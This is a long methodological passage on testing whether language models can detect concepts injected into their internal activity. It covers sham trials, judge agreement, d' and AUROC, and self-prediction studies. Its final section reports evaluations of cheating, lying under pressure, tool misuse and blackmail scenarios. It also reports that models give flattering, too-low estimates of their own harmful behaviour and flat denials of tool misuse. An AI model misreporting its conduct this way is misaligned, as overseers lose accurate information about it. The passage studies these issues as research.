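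### Checking the judge

A judge can err by accepting a claim that isn't there or by missing one that is. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake is more common, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting the two rates separately. It describes a model that marked answers against a checklist and accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

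If t is the true share of replies that claim a detection, a is the judge's false-accept rate and r is its false-reject rate, the judge will report:

reported share = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Suppose that 20% of injected replies and no control replies actually claim a detection. A judge with the error rates above would report about 28% and 10%, a difference of 18 percentage points instead of 20. Equal error rates in both conditions therefore shrink the difference. Now suppose that no reply in either condition claims a detection, but the judge sees which replies came from injected trials and wrongly counts 10% of only those as claims. It would report 10% for injected replies and zero for controls, a difference due entirely to the judge's errors.

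For this reason, the judge should not know which condition a reply came from. The experimenter can remove the labels and shuffle the replies, though garbled text may still reveal that a trial was injected. Coding the concept is harder to do blind. Lederman and Mahowald's judge saw the target concept throughout, whereas Lindsey's instructions for judging coherence and a plain "yes" do not mention it.

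Having the judge pick the concept from a list, as in the test that shuffles hidden conditions, avoids this problem. Lindsey did this in another experiment, asking models what word they thought of while reading a sentence. The judge picked which of ten words was most closely related to the model's answer, and its instructions did not identify the injected word.

The judge may also rely on material that the rule excludes. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which studies how instructions to pursue profit affect models' behaviour, checked this directly by having its judges rescore 3,600 trials with the models' written reasoning hidden. The main effect fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points.

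The next step is for people to code a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one category is rare. If two coders each find detections in 10 of 100 replies, they would agree on 82% by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

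A sample with equal numbers of each verdict avoids this problem. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 50 items that a judge had passed and 50 that it had failed. The people coding them could not see the verdicts or which model had produced each item. They agreed with the judge on 91% of the items, and since chance agreement was 50%, kappa was 0.82. For a self-report experiment, the sample should also include both injected and control trials.

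Agreement between people sets a standard for the judge. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, two people coded 100 replies, and their kappa with each other was 0.68 on the distinction behind the main result. The judge's kappa with each person was 0.71 and 0.81, so it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other.

High agreement can still mean that everyone is responding to the same irrelevant feature. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that a program that looked only at surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant property, and change it when a small edit does. Here, swapping one stock opener for another should leave the code unchanged, and changing "I notice something" to "I notice nothing" should reverse it.

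### Why engagement is harder to code

The judge in Maczan's study of disclaimers coded 9,600 texts, and Maczan hand-coded 87 texts to check it. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 1.00 for whether a text contained a disclaimer and 0.88 for how strongly the model referred to itself, scored from 0 to 2.

Maczan attributes the perfect score to the wording. A phrase such as "I'm just a language model" is easy to spot, so agreement about it does not show that the judge can make subtle distinctions. The sample was also so small that, even with no disagreements in 87 texts, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 3%. Only one person coded the texts, so the judge's agreement with that person cannot be compared with agreement between people.

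Coding the degree of self-reference takes more judgement. The 0.88 is a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 as four times as serious as one between 1 and 2. This kind of weighting can change the result a lot. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, the two people's codes on the full scale gave a kappa of 0.56 without it and 0.81 with it.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They tested several ways of making models write about a chosen concept, including altering the models' internal activity. They then scored 1,200 texts without knowing where each came from and compared their scores with a judge's. Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 on whether the concept was present but only 0.46 on whether the text followed the instruction.

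Much of the gap arose because models told to "explain a belief" would define the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular belief. In 176 such cases, the judge gave full marks while the people saw only a weak connection to the instruction. Macocco and colleagues found that agreement on instructions came close to agreement on the other measures once they allowed for this mismatch.

A model might answer "What is happening in your processing?" by explaining that language models process tokens through many layers. The reply is on topic, fluent and true, but the model could give it on every trial. If the rule requires only that a reply engage with the question, the judge must decide whether this reply counts. Requiring a claim about the particular trial gives the judge a more definite criterion.

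### Giving the model fixed options

An experimenter can avoid much of this work by restricting the answers. Zou and colleagues showed models ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to answer with the label of the affected token or with "none". The researchers took the permitted answer with the highest score as a first token, instead of letting the model write a reply.

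This format needs no judge, and every answer is either right or wrong. A model guessing evenly among the ten positions would be right on 10% of injected trials. The model also can't infer the injection from strange words in its own reply, because it hasn't written any. Zou and colleagues still count any label as noticing a change, but only the right label as locating it.

The restriction also removes information. The model can't name the concept, say that it noticed something but couldn't tell where, or object that it has no access to its own processing. It has to guess a position or answer "none". Taking the most probable permitted answer may produce a "report" even when the model was more likely to write something else, so the experimenter should check the total probability of the permitted answers.

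Fixed options can introduce a new kind of boilerplate, a constant answer. If half the trials are controls with no injection, a model that always answers "none" is right on every control, and so on half of all trials, without monitoring anything. A model that always answers "3" is right on a tenth of the injected trials if the injections are spread evenly.

The labels can also affect the answers. On prompts with no injection, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered "none" 29 times out of 30 when the labels were the letters A to J in order, but only 4 times out of 30 when they were digits in shuffled order.

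Zou and colleagues took precautions against such habits. Before the experiment, they measured which tokens and positions each model preferred when nothing had been injected, and removed tokens with a strong bias. They shuffled the labels in half of the settings so that a model's preferred digit would not always refer to the same place. They also scored injected and control trials separately, which shows whether a model always answers "none". An experimenter using any closed format should report how often the model gave each answer in each condition, as one would count openers in free text.

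Researchers can combine the two formats by asking the closed question first and then inviting an explanation. They need to code the explanation separately from the answer, because the model can see its first answer when it writes the explanation and may only be elaborating on it.

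## Comparing with trials in which there is nothing to notice

After using a coding rule to turn replies into counts, the experimenter has to compare them with counts from trials in which there was nothing to notice. Concept injection allows this comparison because the experimenter chooses which trials have something to notice.

### Injecting a concept

For each token it processes, a language model holds a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its results to it, and the final version determines the next token. In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers.

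To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the list at one layer, just before the reply. That recording also reflects everything else about the prompt, such as the fact that it is a request. Lindsey therefore made the same recording for many other words and subtracted their average. The remainder is the concept vector, a list of numbers for what is particular to bread. To inject the concept, the experimenter adds this vector to the model's activity while it processes something unrelated:

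altered activity = normal activity + strength × concept vector

Suppose the list had only three numbers, (4, 1, 7) for bread and (3, 1, 5) on average for other words. The vector for bread would be the difference, (1, 0, 2). At strength 2, the experimenter would add (2, 0, 4) to the list the model had computed.

In Lindsey's experiment, the injection began just before the question about injected thoughts and lasted until the end of the reply. The prompt never mentioned the concept, so the injection must have influenced any model that named it.

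The injection strength has to fall within a narrow range. Weak injections usually produced the standard denial. With "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Strong injections overwhelmed the model. With "vegetables", it ignored the question and wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and at still higher strengths the text was often garbled. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at strengths 2 and 4. These numbers don't carry over to other models. For example, Lederman and Mahowald needed strengths of 7 to 10 for Llama 3.1 405B.

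### Sham trials

A sham trial is a control trial with the same prompt but no injection. The prompt should make a denial a reasonable answer. For example, Lederman and Mahowald told their models that half the trials would be controls. A claim of detection is a hit on an injected trial and a false alarm on a sham trial. The hit rate, H, is the share of injected trials with a hit, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sham trials with a false alarm.

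A hit rate can be misleading without the false alarm rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model reported a detection on about 40% of injected trials, twice the success rate of Claude Opus 4.1, but also on 42.3% of sham trials, so its reports carried no information about the injections. The version with post-training gave no false alarms. Lindsey found that Anthropic's base models also gave frequent false alarms and never did better on injected trials than on shams.

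The kind of post-training matters too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* follows the open model OLMo 3.1 32B through its training. After the model was trained to imitate example replies, it claimed detections 11.5 percentage points more often on sham trials than on injected ones. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse replies, false alarms fell to almost zero, and the model claimed detections 9.8 points more often on injected trials than on sham ones.

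The wording of the question also affects how often models raise false alarms. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept. Without the sham trials, an experimenter might have counted all 21 positive replies as detections.

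### Measuring the difference

The simplest comparison is H − F, the subtraction that defines the working test for self-monitoring, but its size depends partly on how readily a model says yes. People differ in the same way. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* gives the example of a fingerprint-matching task in which experts leaned towards answering "different" and novices towards "same". A person who starts to say "same" more often will get more hits and more false alarms without getting any better at telling fingerprints apart.

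Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from this bias. It assumes that every trial produces some amount of evidence and that the observer says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Evidence on sham trials follows one bell curve, and evidence on injected trials follows another of the same width. The measure d' (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations:

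d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A cautious model with 31% hits and 7% false alarms has a d' of about 1, and so does a less cautious one with 69% hits and 31% false alarms. The two models are equally sensitive but have different thresholds.

A model that always says "something changed" has hit and false-alarm rates of 100%. Because z(1) is infinite, both rates need a small correction before d' can be calculated. With equal numbers of sham and injected trials, the correction changes both rates equally, so d' is 0. A model that always denies a change also scores 0.

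Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two ways of handling rates of 0 and 1. One changes only those rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. The other adds 0.5 to every count and 1 to every total, even when no rate is extreme. In simulated experiments, the second method usually came closer to the true d' and always underestimated it, whereas the first could overestimate or underestimate it.

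AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, makes fewer assumptions. Imagine picking one injected trial and one sham trial at random and comparing how strongly the model claimed a detection on each. AUROC is the probability that the injected trial has the stronger claim, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. It suits graded answers such as "80% sure", but it also works for a plain yes or no, where it reduces to

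AUROC = (1 + H − F) / 2

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 injected and 100 sham trials. The model says "I notice something unusual" on 70 of the injected trials and names the correct concept on 20 of those.

No concept is injected on a sham trial, so the experimenter pairs each sham trial with an injected trial and checks whether the sham reply names the injected trial's concept. A model that always says "apple" will then be right equally often in both conditions. In this example, the model makes the stock remark on 60 sham trials and never names the paired concept.

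For the stock remark, d' = z(0.70) − z(0.60) = 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27. The second pair of counts includes a zero, so it needs the correction. The rates become 20.5/101 and 0.5/101, and d' = −0.83 − (−2.58) = 1.75.

| Report | Injected trials | Sham trials | d' | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I notice something unusual" | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Names the correct or paired concept | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.75 | 0.60 |

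The stock remark is much more common than the names, but it is weak evidence. With so few trials, the 95% interval for its d' runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the model may not distinguish the two conditions. The names appear only in trials where the experimenter injected the concept.

The two measures give different sizes for the second effect. The AUROC of 0.60 is modest because the model named nothing correctly on 80 injected trials. The d' is high because there were no false alarms, but it also depends on the number of sham trials. If there were no false alarms in 1,000 sham trials, d' would rise to about 2.46, even though the model's behaviour would be the same. Experimenters should therefore publish the four counts along with either measure.

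### Detections in large models

Lindsey's experiment injected 50 concepts at layers throughout the models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The success rate of about 20% came from Opus 4.1 at its best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. The released models raised no false alarms, but some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, raised many.

The result also depends on which concepts are injected. Opus 4.1 was most successful with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so a different list might have given a different rate. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50, on two of the largest open models. Testing each concept at 15 layers and five strengths gave 61,575 injected trials for Qwen3-235B, and there were 26,272 for Llama 3.1 405B.

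Across layers, the share of usable replies that claimed a detection ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama. The share that named the right concept was much lower, at most 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. There were no false alarms in 30 sham trials for Qwen or 50 for Llama.

With only 30 trials, Qwen would have about a 4% chance of raising no false alarms even if its true false-alarm rate were 10%. The 53.9% is far above any plausible false-alarm rate, but the 3.6% at the worst layer is not. Lederman and Mahowald could easily have settled this by running a few hundred more sham trials.

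### When the injection causes the "yes"

Sham trials can show that a model says yes to everything, but because they contain no injection, they can't show whether an injection makes the model say yes whatever the question. To test for that, the experimenter also needs trials that include the injection but ask a question whose correct answer is no.

Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions of this kind while injecting the same concepts, and found no increase in positive answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 questions, including "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and injected the ten concepts that each model had detected most often. Qwen normally answered no to 18 of the questions. Under injection, it answered yes to each of 17 of those less than 3% of the time. It answered yes to the other one, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", 22.7% of the time, which may have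 the same cause as its tendency to guess "apple".

A smaller model failed this test completely. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured its scores for "YES" and "NO", the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. At the most effective setting, the injection raised the score for "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when it was about something like breathing underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a general push towards "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also reports this problem in small open models, but notes that it may not arise in larger ones.

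Hahami and colleagues were right to compare scores, because the same rise in score can change the answers to one question and not another. A rise of 3 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 20. If the chance of "yes" on the detection question is 5%, this rise brings it to about 51%. If the chance on the underwater question is 0.001%, the same rise brings it to only 0.02%. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would see a large effect on one question and none on the other, and could wrongly conclude that the injection affected only the model's reports about itself.

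Lindsey's comparison of answers doesn't rule out a uniform push towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald came closer to ruling it out by estimating the odds of "yes" at successive layers while their models answered the factual questions. At most layers, the injection left the odds unchanged or lowered them, so a uniform push is an unlikely explanation for the detections in their two large models.

Another test is to subtract the vector instead of adding it. If adding the vector makes a model say yes by pushing it towards "yes", subtracting it should push the model towards "no". Lindsey found that subtracted concepts were about as effective as added ones at a suitable strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a version of this test that used pairs drawn from concepts the model often detected. In 23.3% of the pairs, both opposite directions triggered detection. A single "yes" direction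 cannot explain those cases, though it may contribute to the others.

### Default guesses

Under Lindsey's rule, a model gets no credit if it notices a change but names the wrong concept. Qwen's wrong guesses suggest that this happens often, since 74.8% of them were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should resemble the injected concepts, as "rain" resembles "snow". Lederman and Mahowald found no such resemblance. Even with every "apple" excluded, the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

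Qwen's "yes" could depend on the injection even if the "apple" that follows is only a default guess, just as a smoke alarm can show that there is a fire without showing which room it is in. When told to "Name a word", with no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so the word is little evidence about the trial.

But a default guess doesn't prove that the model detected anything first. In Lindsey's experiment, one version of Claude trained to avoid refusals often guessed "apple" when it wrongly answered "yes" on sham trials. The evidence for detection has to come from comparing the rate of "yes" answers across conditions.

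### Right names for the wrong reason

A correct name has a different weakness as evidence, since the model may produce it without noticing anything. Researchers often add concept vectors to make models write about a subject, a technique called activation steering. The vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. Once the model has written "Yes, the thought is about", a noun should come next, and the steering may be enough to make that noun "bread".

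Pairing sham trials with concepts cannot solve this problem, because sham trials involve no steering. The d' of 1.75 in the worked example shows that the injection affected which words the model chose, but not that the model noticed it. Lindsey's rule that the claim must come before the name gives some protection.

Steering might even produce the claim. If the injection makes the model more likely to talk about bread, saying "yes" would be the easiest way to introduce the subject. Lindsey tested this by changing the end of the question to "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice." The model could then mention bread after a denial, but its success rate was still 18% in 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a stricter version that penalised the model for mentioning any concept. Gemma and Qwen still detected some injections and gave no false alarms.

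Lederman and Mahowald then separated detection from naming by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. In their main experiment, it had continued while the model wrote its reply. After the change, Qwen's replies claimed a detection almost as often as before, but they mentioned the correct concept much less often when the injection was in the second half of the model's layers.

Replacing the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the concept itself, such as "Bread," had a similar effect. It raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by up to 11.4. Naming improved more than detection at every layer. The visible word caused no false alarms on sham trials, so the models were not simply reacting to an odd word in the conversation.

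Each kind of report needs its own comparison. A "yes" could come from a general push towards agreement, so the experimenter compares it with answers to other questions asked during an injection. Steering could also produce a correct name, so the experimenter has to check whether the model claimed a detection independently of the word.

### Questions closer to the real one

Factual questions may be too easy to serve as controls, because the model is certain of the answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, and by up to 39.1 points on questions about injected thoughts. But the change was sometimes larger on confusing questions than on those about injected thoughts. An injection might affect the answer to any question the model is uncertain about.

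Lederman and Mahowald designed controls that resemble the real question more closely. In each case they injected a concept into the model, but asked about something else:

- **Another model.** The model read a conversation in which a researcher asked a different model about injected thoughts, then judged whether that other model had received one.
- **Having hands.** The researcher claimed to be able to give the model the feeling of having hands, and asked whether it had hands it could feel.
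- **A cow.** The researcher asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

All three prompts told the model about an intervention that might have happened, but the model had no evidence for a "yes" in any of them.

At many layers, Qwen and Llama said yes about the other model as often as about themselves. An injection at those layers seems to make them agree with any claim of this type, so their "yes" cannot count as a report about themselves. A model may be detecting its own disturbance and attributing it to the wrong model, but we can't distinguish that from a tendency to agree using the answers alone.

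Results were better at other layers, from 20 to 35, where Qwen claimed detections in itself much more often than in the other model. Even so, with the injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it said in 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and it answered yes to the question about the cow in 16.3%. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

Detection rates in these layers ranged from about 30% to 60%, higher than for any of the false claims. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have some ability to detect injections. Answers to the hands question suggest that agreement with strange claims could account for half or more of the positive answers, so the raw detection rate overstates that ability.

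The remaining difference might also arise because a general push towards "yes" works better on the more plausible claim. A researcher can inject a concept into a model but cannot give it hands. The question about another model avoids this objection because both claims are equally plausible, which makes it the most useful of the three controls.

After publishing an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald found a problem with comparing a model's answers about itself with its answers about another model. The question about another model used a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in the same long format, its detection rate at the early layers also fell. Much of the difference in detection rate between the two questions had come from the format.

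Lederman and Mahowald tried again with a short prompt that told Qwen to look for thoughts injected into a second participant called "Chat". Qwen said yes about Chat far more often than it had about the model in the long prompt, though in many cases still significantly less often than about itself. They had taken the original gap as evidence that the models have direct access to their own states. They still see some support for that view but are less confident in it, because the results depend so much on the prompt.

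### Eight smaller models

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (OWMI), found no detection of changes to a model's internal activity. Ferrara made over 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training). Ferrara gave each model a test question, such as an arithmetic problem, altered part of its internal activity, and asked whether its computation had changed. Each altered trial had a matching sham trial with the same test question.

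The most precise result comes from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, their AUROC was about 0.5007. In other words, if each altered trial is compared with an unaltered one, the models claimed a change more strongly in the altered trial about 5,007 times in 10,000, counting ties as half. Ferrara considers an advantage this small useless for detection. The broader comparison, which covered all eight models, had only 508 pairs and an overall d' of 0.

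Models reached this score in opposite ways. In the broader comparison, Qwen2.5-7B denied any change on every usable trial, altered or sham, while Mistral-7B reported a change on 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of sham trials. Someone who saw only the altered trials would have thought that Mistral detected changes very well and Qwen not at all.

Mistral's results also show the danger of small samples. Its d' was 0.538 after 68 pairs and 0.370 after 74. In the larger experiment, with 3,646 pairs, it was 0.022.

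### Matching the damage

Suppose a model reports an injection more often when a "bread" vector is injected than in sham trials, where nothing is injected. It may have responded to something specific about the bread vector, or only to a disruption in its processing. Injecting a random vector can help separate these explanations, provided it is equally disruptive.

Most researchers give the random vector the same length as the concept vector. Ferrara objects that a random vector usually points in a direction that has little effect on the model, so it does less damage than a concept vector of the same length. To solve this, researchers can use an impact-matched perturbation, a random vector whose strength is adjusted until it changes the model's next-token probabilities as much as the concept vector does.

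Ferrara achieved this match only for Qwen2.5-7B, where the effects of the random and intended changes were within about 1% of each other. For Mistral-7B, the random change had about 40% more effect than the intended one. For the other six models, Ferrara used random vectors of a standard length and did not adjust them for impact.

Seven of the eight models claimed a change more often after the random change than after the intended one. Phi-4, for example, did so on 58% of random trials and on 29.5% of intended ones, and the second figure was about the same as its rate on shams. Some disturbances evidently affect what these models report. This comparison cannot show whether Phi-4 noticed the random change or the change pushed it towards "yes".

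Ferrara also checked that the method could register a detection when one occurred. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on 400 random patterns had to report 100 new ones. It was right on all 100 altered trials and all 100 shams, giving a d' of 5.15, the highest value the correction allows with that many trials. A small model can therefore learn to report this kind of change, and the scoring registers its correct reports. The result doesn't show that a model without such training would detect every change in the study equally well.

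### Why the results differ

The formula for yes-or-no answers puts the studies on a common scale. The first row counts only replies that named the right concept, and the next two count any usable reply at the best layer that claimed detection.

| Model | Study | Injected minus sham | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | about 20 points | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9 points | 0.77 |
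| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7 points | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8 points | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | Ferrara | 0.14 points | 0.5007 |

Scoring affects these numbers but cannot explain the whole difference. Lindsey's rule is the strictest and still gives a clearly positive result. Lederman and Mahowald's rates would be lower if they counted garbled replies as failures. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also favours a positive finding, but there were no false alarms, so that choice could hardly have raised chance performance to 53.9%.

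Size, the most obvious explanation, fits the table fairly well, but among Lindsey's models other than Opus 4 and 4.1, the more capable ones did not reliably do better. Small models also succeed when the question is asked differently. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences and injected a concept during one of them. The model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. A push towards "yes" cannot produce that result, since none of the ten answers is "yes".

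That success depended on which layer received the injection. In Hahami and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B did best with injections in the first few layers and fell to chance beyond layer 8. Ferrara included the same model but altered it at layer 16. Tests on three other models covered layers 8 to 31 and also found nothing. None of these tests covered the earliest layers.

The studies also differ in an important way in the type of change they made. Lindsey added concepts, as did Lederman and Mahowald, whereas most of Ferrara's interventions, such as setting part of the activity to zero, had no identifiable meaning. Large models are also worse at reporting meaningless changes. Opus 4.1 reported random vectors on only 9 of 100 trials, and only when the vectors were much stronger than the concepts it could detect. In *Latent Introspection*, random noise of the same size as a concept vector had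 almost no effect on the answers.

The strength of the injection may matter for the same reason. Lindsey tried several strengths and reported results from the effective range, as did Lederman and Mahowald. Ferrara varied the strength for two models and used a single setting for the rest, so some of the changes to those other models may have been too weak to notice. Ferrara also altered the models' activity only while they processed the prompt, but this probably matters less, because Qwen3-235B still detected injections that stopped when the prompt ended.

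Finally, the experiments differed in how the models had to answer. Lindsey's prompt explained the experiment and let the model reply freely, while Ferrara required replies in a fixed computer-readable format. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a rigid format reduced detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3-235B, so Ferrara's format may have hidden an ability to detect in the smaller models.

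A fair test of the effect of model size would inject the same concepts into small and large models of one family, using the same prompt and strengths matched for their effect on the output. Ferrara's result is strong evidence that small models don't spontaneously report one class of changes, but it doesn't contradict the detections in large models.

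## Testing whether a report needs inside information

A comparison with sham trials can show that a report depends on a model's state, but not that the model needed inside information to make it. Even a specific, varied and accurate reply can be general knowledge about AI systems put in the first person.

Psychologists met the same problem with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described, and found that the two were often much alike. They concluded that people often explain themselves using everyday theories about why people act, not by observing their own thinking. Such an explanation may be correct, but an outsider could reach it using the same theories.

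Privileged access is access to your own states that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. To test whether a language model has privileged access, the experimenter asks an outside observer to make the same report and checks whether the model's report is more accurate.

### Asking models to predict themselves

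Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran this test on models' descriptions of how they behave. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to a user who disagrees, cheating for points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, two aspects of how an airline's booking agent handles forbidden requests, and scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail or worse. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and they tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without written-out reasoning, which made twelve entries from six developers.

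Each evaluation has several conditions. When the behaviour is giving in to a user, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user insists on another. Blandfort and Pawar measured these rates, then asked the model to predict them. They scored the predictions with the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

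Here pᵢ and mᵢ are the predicted and measured rates in condition i, and p̄ and m̄ are their averages. An r of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of maths questions, 20% of law questions and 30% of history questions. If it predicts 0%, 10% and 20%, r is 1, although every prediction is too low. Blandfort and Pawar scored the overall level separately, and gave a correlation of zero to any model that predicted the same rate in every condition.

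Measured rates contain sampling noise, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. For each model and evaluation, the researchers estimated the highest correlation the noise allowed, and dropped combinations where it was too low. They chose the prompts using one set of conditions and reported results on another, after writing down what they expected to find.

The table shows the average correlations with the target model's behaviour. In the last column, the other models answer about themselves, and their average answer serves as the prediction for the target model.

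| Information given | Target model about itself | Target model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Direct self-reports were almost useless. Showing the model the exact items helped a great deal, but it helped about as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" rather than the model itself (the difference between the two correlations was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03). Other models' answers about themselves did even better, though some of that lead may come from averaging, which cancels out individual errors.

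Giving a model its own record had a similar result. When models saw their measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rest, they reached +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28. The analyst may be better at reading records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six of the models read each other's records. The six predicted their own rates no better than they predicted each other's (+0.24 against +0.25).

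### Whose behaviour the answers fit

The identity-transfer control avoids the problem of averaging. It scores each model's answers about itself against the behaviour of every model. If the answers contain self-knowledge, they should fit the answering model's behaviour best. With the exact items, the answers scored +0.27 against the answering model's own behaviour and +0.25 against other models' behaviour.

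The advantage had looked larger in two evaluations, tool misuse (+0.21) and factual accuracy (+0.17), on the conditions used to choose the prompts. On the new conditions, it fell to −0.11 and +0.03 respectively. An experimenter who had stopped after the first set would have reported self-knowledge in two areas that the new conditions did not support.

These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to each model:

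model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that noise allows. The share was about 0.04 for factual accuracy, since models tend to find the same subjects hard, and 0.76 for demographic bias. In the bias evaluation, the models also saw everything that defined a condition, whereas for the booking agent they saw only the start of a long interaction. The bias evaluation is therefore the fairest single test. Its three correlations with exact items were nearly equal: +0.26 for the model about itself, +0.26 for AI agents in general and +0.29 for other models.

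The answers based on exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behaviour after controlling for the other models' average behaviour. This correlation came mostly from the bias and giving-in evaluations. It could reflect self-knowledge, or a way of reading the items that the other models' average doesn't capture.

Another result suggests a third source. When a model predicted how a different, named model would do on factual questions, its predictions matched its own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). The model seems to start working on a question as it reads it, and this work seems to affect its prediction no matter which model the prediction is about. The prediction then draws on inside information in a sense, but the model does not report that information as being about itself.

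The study is about habits across many situations, which no single run of a model contains, so it doesn't test whether a model can notice something happening in its current processing. It also had only 7 to 33 conditions per evaluation. Large models' direct self-reports were better than small models' by only 0.02, but the interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a real improvement is still possible.

### Flattering answers

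Asking about "you" did affect the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar decided on this analysis after seeing the results, so the result needs to be replicated.

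A flattering answer can be the more accurate one. For cheating, direct self-reports averaged 2 points below the measured rates, while answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, self-reports were 19 points too low and general answers were 7 points too low, but their typical errors were about the same size (25 and 27 points).

A model might contain information about its own habits that its direct answers don't reveal. When asked about tool misuse, every model output the same flat denial in every condition. Blandfort and Pawar therefore used the list experiment, a method from survey research that avoids asking about a sensitive behaviour directly. They give the model a list of behaviours and ask only how many it would do, so it never has to name a particular one. If the average count is 1.4 without the sensitive behaviour on the list and 1.7 with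 it, the implied rate for that behaviour is 30%.

The researchers tried this with the six smaller models on four evaluations, and the resulting rates did not correlate with behaviour (correlation 0.00, interval −0.09 to +0.10). Using slang and remarking that models do such things all the time stopped one model's denials and raised its correlation on tool misuse to +0.47, but the same wording did not help with the others.

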